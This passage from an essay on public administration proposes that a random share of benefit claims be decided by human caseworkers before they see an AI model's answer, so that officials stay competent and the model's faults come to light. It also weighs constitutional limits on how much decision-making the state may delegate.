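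The parallel with outsourcing is useful because a government can defend each contract as cheaper or better, while the objection is to how much the state has outsourced in total. It is less exact because a contractor has interests of its own, while a model that a ministry owns and controls does not. Cordelli's argument therefore applies most clearly where a private supplier determines how the model treats cases that the law left open. To extend it to a public model, one would have to add that nobody acts in the citizens' name when no official has considered the question.

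Cordelli favours constitutional limits on privatisation, which an ordinary majority could not remove. A constitution could similarly require that human officials remain able to carry out the state's essential functions. Listing particular decisions would be unwise, since nobody can foresee which ones people will need to practise in 2060. A more flexible rule would let parliament create any exception, provided that the total set of decisions reserved for humans did not fall below a fixed size.

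### A random sample that humans judge first

Parliament could reserve a random share of all decisions for humans, instead of a type of decision. For example, the benefits agency could randomly select 10% of new claims. For each one, a caseworker would record her decision and reasons before she can see the model's answer. The agency would then compare her decision with the model's, and a second caseworker would decide any claim where they differ.

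This would require 500 caseworkers, the same number as reserving disability claims for humans, since both involve 1 million decisions a year. But the caseworkers would see every kind of claim, including about 100,000 disability claims, and beginners could start with the simple ones. The files would also include approvals. German tax offices already examine some randomly chosen returns, though the tax code does not require officials to do so without seeing the software's assessment.

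The sample would also test the model. Even the 36,000 unaided decisions that 90 reviewers could make in a year would reveal common faults. A fault that affected 10,000 of the 10 million claims would appear in about 36 of those files. A fault that affected only 100 claims would have a 30% chance of appearing at all, and reviewers would probably not recognise it from a single file. With a sample of 1 million, it would appear in about ten files. Complaints remain a better way to find rare errors, because the people affected know where to look. A right to human review would therefore complement the sample.

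Some claimants could object that a lottery decides how the state treats them. The agency could partly answer this by granting a sampled claim if either the human or the model approves it, so that a wrong refusal by the model would not be enough to deny the claimant her money. She would then have an advantage over other claimants, who would have to request a review to get a human's opinion. An equal chance of being drawn seems fair enough for housing benefit, but hardly for a criminal sentence. If every defendant is owed a human judge, providing one for a tenth of defendants is not enough, and the same applies to human control over nuclear launches. Sampling suits large numbers of similar decisions in which humans take part mainly to stay competent and informed.

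Caseworkers could also defeat the purpose by asking a chatbot on their own phones. The agency would have to forbid outside tools during sampled cases and give caseworkers enough time to think, but it could not enforce the ban perfectly.

A sample is as easy to reduce as any other reserve. A minister short of money could propose cutting it from 10% to 9%, and her successor could propose 8%. But each cut would change the same published number, whereas exceptions may be spread across 40 statutes that nobody has read together.
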